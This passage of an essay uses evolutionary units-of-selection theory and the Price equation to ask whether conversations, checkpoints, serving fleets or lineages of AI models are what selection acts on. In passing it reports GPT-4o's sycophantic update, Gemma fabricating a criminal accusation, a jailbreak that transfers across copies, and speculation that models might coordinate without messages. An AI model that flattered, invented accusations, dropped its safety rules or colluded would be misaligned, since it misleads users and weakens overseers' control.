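Changes that parents acquire and pass on are usually called Lamarckian, after the biologist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares this kind of inheritance with Darwinian selection in a mathematical model. Members of a population choose between two actions, and in each generation only one action allows them to reproduce. A lineage grows fastest if the proportion of its members choosing each action matches the probability that the action will succeed. Lo and Zhao permanently change one of these probabilities from 40% to 60%. When the change happens, one member in 10,000 belongs to a lineage already suited to the new conditions, and the rest are suited to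 the old ones.

In the Darwinian version, each lineage's behaviour is fixed, and the better-suited lineage has to outgrow the other. The population takes about 145 generations on average to reduce its lost growth to 1% of the initial level. In the Lamarckian version, the unsuited lineage also learns, closing 10% of its remaining gap in each generation, and the average falls to 22 generations. Lost growth is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so it reaches 1% when the gap shrinks to a tenth, which takes about 22 generations of learning (0.9^22 ≈ 0.1).

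The two versions differ most when no member of the population suits the new conditions. The Darwinian population then cannot adapt, because the evolutionary model has no mutation, while the Lamarckian lineage can adapt by learning alone. A company that repeatedly updates one AI model is in this position, and its AI model can improve every day without any selection between sets of weights.

Lo and Zhao also consider agents that generate variants of themselves, keep the one an evaluator judges best and then learn as before. This takes 6.2 generations with one variant and 3.9 with ten. With one variant there is no selection, so the fall from 22 to 6.2 comes from the assumption that every variant moves in the right direction. Selection accounts only for the fall from 6.2 to 3.9. These numbers depend on the settings Lo and Zhao chose, but the example shows that a process can generate and test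 variants and still get most of its speed from learning.

### Choosing among checkpoints

Real differential copying begins when a developer has several checkpoints and releases only some of them. Lo and Zhao draw the same parallel, comparing variants to offspring and the choice among them to differences in reproductive success. The developer loads the chosen checkpoint across the fleet and may use it as the parent of the next model, while storing or deleting the others. Lewontin's three conditions hold here, as they do in population-based training.

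Conversations are only one source of those results. Before Cursor releases a new version of Composer, it runs tests that include CursorBench, its own set of programming tasks. Cursor doesn't release a checkpoint that fails them, so performance on the test tasks determines whether a checkpoint reaches users. If Cursor skipped the tests and replaced the old checkpoint on a fixed schedule, the new weights would still spread, but because they were newer, not because they performed well.

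OpenAI's A/B tests compare versions by total ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use across thousands of conversations. Such a comparison can need many conversations to detect a small difference. Cursor, for example, reported a 3.13% fall in dissatisfied follow-ups. If users sent these in 10% of sessions with the old version, the new rate would be about 9.7%. Cursor would then need around 72,000 sessions with each version for the difference to be twice its standard error, the usual measure of how far chance alone would move it.

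The pooled record distinguishes the two checkpoints, as it does the game-playing networks in population-based training, so it is a better candidate than the single session for the interactor in this kind of selection.

Pooling does not make the measure good, though. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI trained on thumbs ratings and then used them as one of the measures in its A/B test, so the choice among versions was open to the same error as the training. Lo and Zhao found the same problem in their model. When they gave the evaluator a wrong target, generating more variants only brought the agents to the wrong behaviour sooner. Natural selection eventually corrected the population because it depended on actual reproduction, not the evaluator's judgement, but the correction was slow when the error was small.

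A model that does well in use may also leave no descendants. Cursor built both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 from the same checkpoint of Kimi K2.5, a model published by the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor could reuse the data and methods it had developed for Composer 2, but Composer 2.5 did not inherit anything that existed only in Composer 2's weights.

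## The whole fleet

After a developer chooses a checkpoint, the operator decides how many copies of it to run. A popular model may need hundreds of copies across several data centres, and the number changes from hour to hour. That number is an outcome of selection, and an interactor has to be one of the causes of that outcome. The fleet may seem the obvious candidate for the interactor because it grows when people use the model more and disappears when the operator retires it, but these are changes in the number of copies.

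### How a fleet follows its load

People send most of their requests during the working day. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern at AI Ping, a Chinese service that connects customers to models run by many companies. Requests were lowest between 6 and 8 in the morning, peaked between 3 and 4 in the afternoon and levelled off in the evening.

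*Spot Markets for AI Inference* (2026) reports that, over 30 days on a public marketplace, the busiest hour of the day had 2.6 times as many tokens as the quietest. If the quietest hour needed 100 served copies, the busiest would need 260. An operator who kept all 260 running would use 69% of their capacity on average, equivalent to about 179 copies.

Operators therefore use a program called an autoscaler to add and remove copies. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) describes one that collects the rate of incoming requests, the average length of inputs and outputs, and the delays users experience. The autoscaler then calculates the cheapest number of copies that would keep the delays within a set limit, and other software starts or stops copies to match.

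ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, mostly uses a simpler rule, which Li, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taming the Chaos*, explain:

new number of copies = current number × (measured tokens per second per copy ÷ target tokens per second per copy).

If 40 copies are running with a target of 1,000 output tokens a second each, and the software measures 1,300 each, it raises the number of copies to 52. It ignores small differences and waits for a set time between changes so the fleet doesn't keep growing and shrinking. Before shutting a copy down, it stops sending requests to that copy but leaves it running for a while, and brings it back if delays increase. On one chat service, this system cut the use of chips by 41.3%.

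The size of a fleet doesn't follow demand exactly. In *Cap-and-Track* (2026), a new copy typically took between 136 and 159 seconds to load its model and start work. Answering every request to one classification service immediately would have taken 25 chips on average but 99 in the busiest hour. The operator held requests in a queue instead and changed the fleet's size only five times. Major providers also charge half price for work that can wait up to a day, which helps them fill idle copies at night.

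ByteDance's engineers compared eight signals for deciding when to add copies: two kinds of delay, plus tokens per second and two measures of chip activity, each taken separately for reading input and generating output. None of them measures the quality of the answers, so a fleet that generated fluent but wrong answers at 1,300 tokens a second per copy would grow as quickly as one that generated working code at the same rate.

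Different models can also compete for the same chips. In *Cross-Model Autoscaling for Shared LLM Serving* (2026), several models share a fixed pool, and software switches capacity between them within seconds so that as many requests as possible, across all of them, meet their time limits. One model can then gain copies while another loses them, because of how much work each has waiting. In *Cap-and-Track*, a shared pool took chips back from one group of copies 4,163 times in 16 days, or about 260 times a day. Such losses are drift unless the weights affected which copies lost their chips.

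### Whether one conversation adds anything to the total

Brandon's screening-off test shows what follows from scaling by totals. Let N be the number of copies the software chooses next, T the total load it has measured, and Q the quality of one conversation that contributed to that load. Then

P(N | T and Q) = P(N | T).

This holds exactly for a rule like ByteDance's, because the software calculates N from T and the current number of copies and has no record of Q. Quality (Q) alone also predicts N much less well than the total (T) does, so T screens off Q. T also screens off the length of any one conversation, because once we know the total, it doesn't matter which conversations produced it.

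This doesn't make the fleet the interactor, because the total comes later in the causal chain than the conversations, and the test tends to favour later causes.

It is fairer to compare the total with a complete list of the conversations' lengths. Once we know either, the other doesn't improve our prediction of the number of copies. Brandon's definition requires one of the two to be the better predictor, so neither screens off the other. The test shows that a single conversation is a poor predictor, but it can't distinguish between the fleet and all of its conversations considered one by one.

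Over months, people make the important decisions about a model, and they consider more than totals. If two models have equal traffic but one has given a dangerous answer that reached the newspapers, its operator is more likely to withdraw it. For that decision, the total no longer screens off the single conversation.

### What the copies have in common

All the copies in a fleet have the same weights, so they tend to share the same flaws. A message that gets one copy to ignore its safety rules will probably work on the others too. But as with the aphid clone, this resemblance doesn't by itself mean that the copies interact with the environment as a unit.

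A fleet fits Hull's early description of an individual better, since it begins on a release date and an operator can announce its end date. The end can be less sharp than the announcement suggests, though. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, but *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that programmers could still use it through the API, which lets other software send requests to a model.

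The best argument for treating the fleet as one interactor is that its parts share a common fate. On 1 June 2026, requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 began failing more often than usual. Anthropic's *Sonnet 4.5 elevated errors* (2026) lists the chat website, developer console, API and coding tool Claude Code as affected at the same time. Anthropic marked the problem resolved 20 minutes after its first notice.

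A rollback has a more lasting effect than an outage. When OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, it replaced the copies of that checkpoint, including those that had never flattered anyone, with copies of an older one. One set of weights lost copies and another gained them, so the replication was differential in Hull's sense.

### Faults that affect part of a fleet

Other faults have affected only some of a model's copies. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains how three bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers in August and early September 2025. Anthropic ran its models on three kinds of chip, designed by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and the bugs came from this infrastructure, not the weights.

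One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected about 0.8% of the model's requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The misdirected share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

A fault that affects a small share of requests can reach a large share of users, because each user sends many messages. If each message had an independent 1% chance of failing, someone who sent 36 messages would have a 30% chance of at least one failure. These failures were not independent, though, because once the wrong kind of server had handled a request, the same server was likely to handle the follow-up messages. Some users therefore received many poor replies while others received none. Replies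 in one conversation were much more likely to succeed or fail together than copies across the fleet were.

Anthropic added in *Model output quality* (2025), a series of notices posted during the incident, that one of the bugs had also affected Claude Opus 3. So the boundary of a fault can depend on the machines, and may include only part of one fleet together with part of another that runs different weights.

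Copies with the same weights can also work under different instructions and inside different products. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code complained for six weeks about declining quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes that affected Claude Code and two related products but not the API. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users reported very different symptoms. The weights had not changed, and someone using the same model through the API could have had good results while Claude Code users were having problems.

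Served copies of a model rarely affect one another's answers. If one fails, the load balancer sends its requests to other copies, increasing their load, but Anthropic says that it never lowers a model's quality because of high demand. This influence is weak compared with the effect of an early mistake on the rest of a conversation or an agent run.

Customers create a stronger link between copies. After one wasp stings a young bird, the bird may avoid other wasps too. Each wasp's success then depends on what the others did, although wasps from different nests never cooperate. Similarly, customers usually can't tell which copy answered them, so they judge the model or the company as a whole. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues* that Anthropic's reputation for reliability had taken "a notable hit". Fortune (2026) reported that the later decline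 in Claude Code, together with Anthropic's slow response and what users saw as hidden price rises, was testing developers' loyalty.

A shared reputation may be enough to make a fleet cohesive by Prieto's minimal standard, because a bad answer from one copy can reduce demand for all the others. But reputation also spreads between fleets, because a company's models share a name, much as harmless hoverflies benefit from having stripes like a wasp's. A customer who gives up on Anthropic because of Sonnet 4 also stops using Opus, which has different weights. The bugs of 2025 lay outside the weights, so any customers who left because of them were lost through drift.

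### Decisions about a model as a whole

People sometimes make one decision that covers every copy of a model. The developer releases the model and sets its price. Websites rank it against other models, and a large company signs a contract to use it for all its staff. A government may ban it, or the developer may recall it after something goes wrong.

A ranking of models is hard to interpret as evidence that a whole fleet is an interactor. Suppose testers put the same 2,000 questions to two models, and the first gets 1,400 right and the second 1,200. Each score is an average over separate answers, like the share of dark moths that survive a season. Birds encounter the moths one at a time, and we wouldn't call all the dark moths together an interactor just because we can calculate their survival rate.

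AI models differ from moths here because people read the averages and act on them. A buyer who sees that one model scored 70% and another 60% may choose the first for 10,000 employees. If any one answer had been different, the score would have changed by a twentieth of a percentage point, and the buyer would almost certainly have made the same choice. The pooled record is then itself a cause of the choice, and it would be odd to call each answer a separate interactor. But the fleet didn't produce that record; a few served copies may have answered all the questions before most of the fleet existed.

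A contract also depends on more than the weights. The buyer may care about price, data protection or how quickly the operator deals with faults, and two operators can offer the same weights on different terms. If a company picks a model because its existing supplier sells it, the weights gain copies without having performed better than a rival's.

A legal ban can have even less to do with performance. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered the companies behind DeepSeek's chatbot to stop processing Italian users' data. The order applied to the whole service, regardless of how good its answers were. It concerned how the companies handled personal data, which doesn't depend on the weights, so any resulting loss of copies of the weights was due to drift.

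### Withdrawal, retirement and protest

The best evidence that a fleet has emergent fitness would be a case where the fate of all its copies differs from what the separate effects of their conversations add up to. Three kinds of case from 2025 and 2026 look promising.

The first is withdrawal after a few incidents. In late October 2025, US Senator Marsha Blackburn complained to Google that its Gemma model had invented an accusation of a serious crime against her. Within days, Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, but kept it available to developers through the API. Gemma must have had many harmless conversations on the site, and if each had slightly improved its prospects, one bad answer could hardly have outweighed them all.

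The outcome was not additive, but it also suggests that a single conversation can be an interactor. If Gemma had answered that one question correctly, it would probably have stayed on the site, even with its other conversations unchanged. Every copy that served the site shared the result of that one conversation. In the GPT-4o rollback, no single conversation seems to have been decisive, and OpenAI acted after complaints about many separate replies.

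The second kind of case is retirement for low use. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT because most people had moved to GPT-5.2. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. If the number of copies simply followed load, GPT-4o would have kept a small share of the copies in ChatGPT, but it kept none.

One practical reason for such a cut-off is that a little-used model costs more per conversation to serve. In the DeepSeek arrangement described earlier, a served copy takes up 22 servers. At the speeds and conversation lengths used there, it could handle about 1.2 million conversations spread evenly over a day before the servers that read input were full. A model with only 100,000 conversations a day would still need all 22 servers, so each conversation would cost about 12 times as much. An operator could use a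 smaller arrangement for an unpopular model, but would still have some fixed costs, such as testing and maintaining it.

Below that point, losing another conversation frees no servers. If use keeps falling, the operator eventually decides that the model isn't worth keeping and removes every copy. The effect of one conversation depends on how many others there are, so we can't divide the total effect into a fixed contribution from each. No single conversation would have saved GPT-4o, for example. This is a better case for the fleet than Gemma's withdrawal, although the threshold comes from the operator's costs and not from anything the copies do to one another.

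The low total isn't a clean measure of GPT-4o's performance, though. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already removed the model once, when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, and then restored it only for paying subscribers. If free users couldn't choose GPT-4o, its share of all users was bound to be small, so OpenAI's earlier decision helped produce the figure it later used to justify retiring the model.

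That restoration is an example of the third kind of case, in which users' protests keep a model in service. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI changed its mind within 24 hours because so many paying customers objected. OpenAI says that some of them needed more time to move their work to another model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. A token count would not have shown this, because two groups of users can generate equal traffic when only one of them may care which model answers.

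An attachment of this kind probably forms over many conversations, so the cause doesn't fit any of the three candidates. It is closest to one person's whole history with a model, which is larger than a conversation and smaller than a fleet. The collective protest also mattered, since one complaint would have been unlikely to bring GPT-4o back.

*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how some users tried to keep GPT-4o after the second announcement as well. Because OpenAI had not published the weights, a home-made version had to use the original through the API or imitate its style with a different model. Using the API adds load to OpenAI's copies of GPT-4o, while imitation spreads its style without copying its weights. OpenAI did something similar to imitation when it used the protesters' feedback to make GPT-5.1 and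 GPT-5.2 warmer.

Developers can also preserve a model after they stop serving it. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released to the public for at least as long as the company exists. Under such a promise, a fleet's performance no longer affects whether its model's weights survive, so preservation does not select among released models. Selection can still happen earlier, when the company chooses which checkpoints to release, and later, if it loads only some of the stored models again.

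### Weights that anyone can serve

A model with published weights has no single fleet that anyone can enlarge, repair or withdraw. Li, He and colleagues counted 29 providers on AI Ping in the last quarter of 2025, and 23 of them offered the DeepSeek-V3/R1 models.

These fleets differed considerably. Some providers responded slowly to fewer than 0.3% of requests, others to nearly 5%. They also had different input length limits and reported errors differently. Providers may compress the weights to save memory, or train them further, without changing the model's name, so the researchers don't assume that everything sold as DeepSeek-V3 has identical weights. Prices varied much less, and most prices for popular models were within 5% of the developer's own.

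Li, He and colleagues therefore argue that customers use a service rather than a model as such. The service combines a model with a provider, a price, a maximum input length, a speed and a level of reliability, all of which can change over time. If they are right, customers interact with something closer to one operator's fleet than to the model in general.

But competition between these fleets may not benefit the weights. The researchers found that DeepSeek-V3.2 generated text about 90% faster on average when software chose a provider for each request than it did on its official service. A customer who switches for that speed still uses DeepSeek-V3.2, so the switch favours the faster provider's hardware and software. The weights benefit only if the better service also attracts people who would otherwise have used a different model.

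Software that chooses a provider for each request also weakens the tie between a customer and any one fleet. Two messages from the same person, even in the same conversation, may go to different companies' fleets. The conversation is then more cohesive than the customer's relationship with any operator.

Withdrawing a model has much less effect once its weights are published. Google could take Gemma off its own website, but it could not delete the copies people had already downloaded. Italy's order to DeepSeek covered the company's own service and did not stop an Italian firm from running the weights on its own computers. At most, the copies run by one operator share a common fate. The model's total number of copies depends on many separate decisions, and others can keep running it after any one operator retires it.

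### Lineages and aspen groves

Some researchers place the unit above the fleet. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) treats a whole trained model as the counterpart of an organism. The population consists of all existing models and their variants. Models reproduce when developers fine-tune them, train new models on their answers or use them to build the next generation. On this view, the adjustments made during one training run are a kind of growth, and selection acts among models and their lineages.

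He lists four conditions for this process to be Darwinian. Three closely match Lewontin's. Fitness here is the chance that people copy, keep or build on a lineage, and it must rise with the lineage's success in use. The fourth condition is that this success depends on how the whole model performs across the relevant range of tasks.

The last condition favours something wider than a conversation, because it makes a model's entire record count. But Dalla Riva assumes this condition rather than deriving it from how people choose models. He also measures fitness by performance on many tasks, whereas the size of a fleet depends on demand, so a fitter model may not have a larger fleet. When Cursor built Composer from Kimi K2.5, it needed only one copy of the weights, however many copies Moonshot was serving. Dalla Riva's idea of inheritance is also broader than copying weights, since it includes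 training a new model on an old one's answers.

His theory predicts that selection between models could lead lineages to track differences that word prediction alone would neglect. Training a model to predict the next word does little to make it track whether a long proof is valid, for example, because validity barely affects which word comes next. People who evaluate finished models may care a great deal about such differences, and they can select for them by building the next generation from the models that do well on their tests. In his simulated selection among very small language models, average error fell slightly but persistently over the generations.

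Dalla Riva doubts that the commercial market meets his assumptions and thinks laboratory populations of small models fit them better. The AI Ping data give some reason for that doubt, since older models such as Qwen2.5-72B and QwQ-32B still received requests after newer versions of Qwen had appeared. Li, He and colleagues suggest that companies may keep a model because they have already tested their own software with it. If so, a model's success depends partly on when it arrived, not just on how well it performs now.

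The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit doubts that there is one right level. He compares AI systems to Pando, an aspen clone in Utah with about 47,000 genetically identical trunks that grow from one root system. Each trunk is an individual in that felling one leaves the others standing, but the whole grove is also a single organism. If someone grafts a branch from another tree onto a trunk or plants a cutting somewhere else, it is unclear what counts as part of Pando. Kulveit thinks individuality in AI is at least as strange, whether we look at a conversation, the character a model plays or the weights.

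A fleet is more like the grove than the aphid clone, because the grove's trunks share a root. If an operator shuts down one served copy, the operator can start another from the master file, much as the root sends up a new shoot. If the operator deletes the master file and every copy, there is nothing left to restore the model from. A model with published weights is more like a grove from which people have taken thousands of cuttings, because the cuttings survive even if the original root is destroyed.

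Kulveit also suggests that similar models might coordinate without exchanging messages, since each could use its own tendencies to predict what the others would do. This would make the copies in a fleet behave more uniformly, but copies can act alike without affecting one another's success. If 1,000 copies independently gave the same bad advice, their conversations would fail for the same reason, but the failures would remain separate until customers or the operator reacted to them together.

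He recommends checking whether a conclusion about AI still holds when we change what we count as the individual. The answer to whether GPT-4o survived its retirement depends on that choice. By March 2026 OpenAI no longer offered it in ChatGPT but still served its weights through the API, and had built some of the warmth its users missed into newer models.

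## Calculating how much selection acts at each level

Biologists have formulas for dividing the effect of selection between individuals and groups. To use them, we decide what counts as an individual and a group, choose a trait and count the copies each individual leaves. We can therefore try Kulveit's advice on two competing AI models and see whether the answer changes with the unit we count.

### The Price equation

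George Price published the best-known of these formulas in 1970:

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz).

Here z is the value of a trait, and w is an individual's relative fitness, meaning the number of copies it leaves divided by the population's average. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when individuals with a high z tend to leave more copies. It equals the average of w × z minus the product of the averages of w and z. E is an average over the population, and Δz is the difference between an individual's trait value and its offspring's.

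In the sooty wood, 60% of dark moths and 30% of pale ones survive the season. If half the moths are dark at the start, average survival is 45%, so w is 1.33 for dark moths and 0.67 for pale ones. If z is 1 for a dark moth and 0 for a pale one, the average of z is the dark moths' share. The average of w × z is 0.67, and subtracting the starting share of 0.5 leaves a covariance of 0.17, which is the rise in the dark share from 50% to 67%.

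The second term is zero when copies are exact. In population-based training, copying the best networks contributes to the covariance, and the training that follows contributes to the second term.

Price extended the equation to groups in 1972. The biologist William Hamilton had written that the idea of group selection must be "treated with reserve" because it had no mathematical foundation. According to Sober (2008), in *A Philosopher Looks at the Units of Selection*, he withdrew his objection after Price's work. In the form that *The Price Equation Program* gives, the equation for groups is

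change in the average of z = Cov(W, Z) + E(W × ΔZ),

where Z is a group's average trait, W is the group's relative fitness and ΔZ is the change in the average inside the group. The first term measures selection between groups, and the second measures selection within them.

Bourrat (2024), in *Independence and the Levels of Selection*, works through a population of four individuals in two pairs. One pair has trait values 1 and 2, the other 2 and 3, and each individual leaves as many offspring as its trait value. The average trait value rises from 2 to 2.25. Half of that rise comes from the second pair leaving more offspring than the first (five versus three), and half from the higher-valued member of each pair leaving more offspring than its partner.

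### Two models with 100 copies each

Suppose models A and B each have 100 served copies. A solves 80% of its tasks and B solves 60%. The available chips can hold 200 copies, both before and after selection. Let z be 1 for a copy of A and 0 for a copy of B, so the average of z is A's share of all copies.

The term for selection within fleets is zero whatever happens next. All copies in a fleet have the same weights before and after, so ΔZ is zero. This holds even if the operator clears half of the copies and loads each of the others twice. The table shows three ways the next 200 copies might be decided.

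| What decides the next 200 copies | Copies of A | Copies of B | Selection between fleets | Selection within fleets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies follow solved tasks | 114 | 86 | +0.07 | 0 |
| One buyer takes the better model | 200 | 0 | +0.50 | 0 |
| One grave incident removes A | 0 | 200 | −0.50 | 0 |

All the selection on weights therefore appears to act on the fleet, even if each solved task separately contributed a small share of the next copies. Sober makes the same point about two groups of zebras, one all fast and the other all slow. If the fast group is less likely to die out, the Price equation counts all the selection as selection between groups, even though lions may simply be catching slow zebras one at a time.

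The result also depends on how we draw the groups. Suppose the copies run in two data centres, each with 50 copies of A and 50 of B, and the number of copies of each again depends on how many tasks it solves. Each centre ends up with 57 copies of A and 43 of B. Neither centre has grown, so selection between centres is zero, and the same +0.07 now comes entirely from selection within them. Okasha (2004), in *Multi-Level Selection, Covariance and Contextual Analysis*, notes that the formula would work even if an investigator drew the groups arbitrarily.

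To tell whether a fleet has emergent fitness, we have to look at how copies were allocated. Suppose each served copy handles 100 tasks, so that A's fleet solves 8,000 and B's solves 6,000. If copies are allocated in proportion to tasks solved, the 200 copies work out to one for every 70 solved tasks, whichever fleet solved them, and A gets 8,000 / 70, or about 114. The fleet's fitness is the sum of small, equal contributions from each solved task, so it is not emergent.

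The single buyer breaks that link, because the outcome depends only on whether A's total is higher than B's. A would still get all 200 copies if it had solved only 6,100 tasks, and none if it had solved 5,900. After the grave incident, A gets no copies despite its 8,000 successes. The fleet's fitness is emergent in both cases, although in the incident one conversation was enough to cause the loss, as it was when Google took Gemma off its AI Studio site.

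Real markets can fall between the extremes. Suppose 200 buyers each choose a model for one copy. Each buyer tries some tasks on both models and tosses a coin if they tie. With one task per model, a buyer chooses A 60% of the time, so A ends up with about 120 copies. With ten tasks per model, a buyer chooses A 84% of the time, which gives A about 167 copies, and with 100 tasks nearly every buyer chooses A. Neither model's quality changes across these cases, only the number of conversations each buyer pools before deciding. The more they pool, the less A's number of copies resembles a sum of separate successes.

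### Contextual analysis

Biologists needed a method that could tell the zebras apart from a herd whose members really do protect one another. Heisler and Damuth took one from the social sciences in 1987, in *A method for analyzing selection in hierarchically structured populations*. Contextual analysis treats the group's trait as a further trait of each member, so that a zebra has its own speed and also the average speed of its herd. A regression then finds the values of β1 and β2 that best fit

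w = β1 × z + β2 × Z + a constant + error.

β1 estimates how much an individual's fitness rises with its own trait when its group's trait stays the same. β2 estimates how much it rises with the group's trait when its own stays the same. If lions only respond to each zebra's own speed, β2 is zero, however much the herds differ in their survival. If a fast herd also protects its slow members, β2 is positive.

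Okasha thinks this method is better than the Price split at detecting group selection, because "group selection" has usually implied that group membership affects an individual's fitness. The two methods also give different results for soft selection, in which every group has the same output. Okasha imagines 50 animals, half of them small, in five groups of ten. Each group leaves 20 offspring, but large animals take more than their share of the group's resources. The proportion of small animals falls from 50% to 29%, a change of −0.21.

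The Price split attributes all of this to selection within groups, because no group outgrew another. Contextual analysis gives −0.35 for selection on individuals and +0.14 for selection on groups, because an animal of either size does better among small neighbours. Okasha prefers contextual analysis, though he accepts that there is no decisive argument for it. Models that compete for a fixed pool of chips are in a similar position, because a pool's total output of copies can't grow, but a model will gain more copies in a pool where its rivals are weak.

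Contextual analysis fails for served copies and their weights because it needs individuals that have the same trait but belong to different groups, and every copy of A is in a fleet made up entirely of A. When copies follow solved tasks, a copy of A has a relative fitness of 1.14 and a copy of B has 0.86. Any β1 and β2 that add up to 0.29 fit those numbers perfectly, so we can credit the whole difference to the copy, to the fleet or to any mixture of the two. Bourrat says that contextual analysis correctly finds no selection on groups in a population where everyone in a group has the same height, but the regression has a unique answer only if height varies at least a little within groups.

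A biologist could create that variation by moving a fast zebra into a slow herd. With AI, an operator could serve A to some of B's customers under B's name. If the operator's orders depended on each copy's results, the copies of A would gain on the copies of B around them. If customers chose by name, the copies of A would do no better than the rest of B's fleet.

### Crediting copies to conversations

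Another way to get variation inside a fleet is to treat the conversation as the individual. Its trait is 1 if the model solved the task and 0 if not. The group's trait is the share of tasks the fleet solved, which is 0.8 for A and 0.6 for B. Both fleets contain successes and failures, so the regression now has a unique answer for any set of fitness values.

But we have to assign the fitness values ourselves. When the number of new copies depends on the number of tasks solved, one reasonable method is to credit the copies to the conversations that succeeded. Since 70% of conversations succeeded, each success has a relative fitness of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, and each failure has zero. The regression then gives β1 = 1.43 and β2 = 0, which attributes the whole effect to the conversation.

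Another reasonable method is to spread a fleet's new copies evenly over all its conversations, since the operator's software responded to their total. Each of A's conversations then has a relative fitness of 1.14 and each of B's has 0.86. Dividing this difference of 0.286 by the 0.2 difference in the fleets' success rates gives β2 = 1.43, with β1 = 0, so the whole effect is now at the fleet level.

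Both methods predict that A's share of copies will rise to 57%, raising the average success rate from 70% to 71.4%. They differ only in how they divide this increase of 0.014 between the two terms of the Price equation. If we credit the successful conversations, the covariance is 0.30, which alone would raise the success rate to 100%. The second term is −0.286, because new copies of A still fail 20% of their tasks and new copies of B still fail 40%. If we spread the credit evenly, the covariance is 0.014 and the second term is zero.

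A newly loaded copy comes from a master file, and no conversation is its parent. Anyone measuring selection among conversations therefore has to choose how to divide the fleet's new copies among them. Biologists don't face this choice with deer, because each fawn has a mother and they can count each doe's fawns. More records of the same kind would not settle the choice. An experiment could show how much one extra success adds to the fleet, but not that a particular new copy belongs to a particular conversation.

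The single buyer's choice is less ambiguous. If we spread the credit evenly over A's conversations, the regression gives β1 = 0 and β2 = 10. If we credit only A's successes, it gives β1 = 1 and β2 = 9. β2 cannot fall below 9 unless some conversation gets negative credit. The fleet's record matters however we assign the credit, because A's successes earned copies while B's equally good successes earned none.

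For the grave incident, spreading the credit evenly gives β2 = −10. Taken literally, this means that a fleet loses copies by solving more tasks. But A lost its copies because of the incident, and its higher success rate was just another difference between A and B. With only two fleets, any property that only one of them has will fit the outcome equally well. This is why field biologists need many groups. *Multilevel selection on individual and group social behaviour in the wild* used 19 years of records and measured traits of the group as a whole, where the classic method averages the members' traits. For fleets, a comparable trait might be the number of outages or the time an operator takes to fix a fault.

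Even a well-fitted regression is only evidence of a cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Heisler and Damuth's own warning that contextual analysis "alone cannot demonstrate causal relationships". Martins and Nomura (2026) similarly conclude in *Beyond formal equivalence*, a review of 94 studies of group selection, that the terms of the Price split do not determine the level at which selection acts, and that their meaning depends on the process that produced the numbers.

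Bourrat has a more basic objection to both methods. He thinks selection at two levels counts as separate only if we could, in principle, change its strength at one level without changing it at the other. In a version of his four-member population where fitness depends equally on an individual's own trait and its pair's average, contextual analysis gives a coefficient of 0.25 at each level. He then lowers one individual's trait from 2 to 1 and keeps everyone's number of offspring the same. The individual coefficient falls to 0.15, but the group coefficient rises to 0.85, because changing a member also changes the group's average.

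His alternative is to measure each member's trait in isolation and credit the group only with the change that comes from being with others. Woodlice, for example, dry out more slowly when they huddle. We could measure how well each one resists drying when alone, then credit the group with any resistance it gains in the huddle.

By Bourrat's test, a fleet contributes nothing to A's success rate, even when a single buyer gives A all 200 copies, because a served copy running alone would also solve 80% of its tasks. Lloyd's test is for emergent fitness, which the fleet has in that case, whereas Bourrat's is for an emergent trait, which it lacks. An advantage of Bourrat's test is that the result doesn't depend on how we credit the copies. Its weakness is that it leaves out the decisions of buyers and operators, which in this example determine whether A gets 114 copies or 200.

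### Two ways to count a group's offspring

So far a fleet's fitness has meant the number of served copies it leads to. Damuth and Heisler pointed out in 1988 that biologists studying multilevel selection measure a group's fitness in two ways. In *multilevel selection 1*, a group's fitness is the number of offspring individuals that its members leave. In *multilevel selection 2*, it is the number of offspring groups. A beehive does well by the first measure if it doubles its number of bees, and by the second if it sends out two swarms. Okasha notes that the group version of the Price equation and contextual analysis both apply only to the first.

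A new fleet appears when another company begins to serve the model. Suppose the developer of A keeps its weights private, and A's fleet grows from 100 copies to 200. B's fleet stays at 100 copies, but its developer has published the weights, and four other companies each start a fleet of ten. A is then ahead by 200 to 140 in copies, but B is ahead by four to none in new fleets. These new fleets descend from the published file, so B's original fleet is their parent only in the loose sense that its good performance may have attracted the other companies.

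Bourrat (2023), in *Multilevel selection 1, multilevel selection 2, and the Price equation*, argues that the two measures describe the same process. Groups consist of individuals, so if group size is limited, a type can't keep producing more individuals without also producing more groups. Over a long enough time, both counts must then favour the same type.

Bourrat allows an exception for groups that can grow without limit. In his example, one type of group leaves two offspring groups, each three times its size, and another leaves three, each twice its size. Both types multiply their members by six in each generation, but after five generations a group of the first type has 32 descendant groups and a group of the second has 243. He thinks species may be like this, since no rule limits how many members a species can have.

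Fleets are more like species than bodies in this respect. An operator with enough chips can expand a fleet from ten copies to 10,000 without dividing it. One model could therefore have most of the world's served copies in a single company's fleet for years, while a rival model's copies were spread across many more fleets. Which model has been more successful depends on whether we want to explain the number of copies or the number of companies that serve them.

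### Compute as the individual

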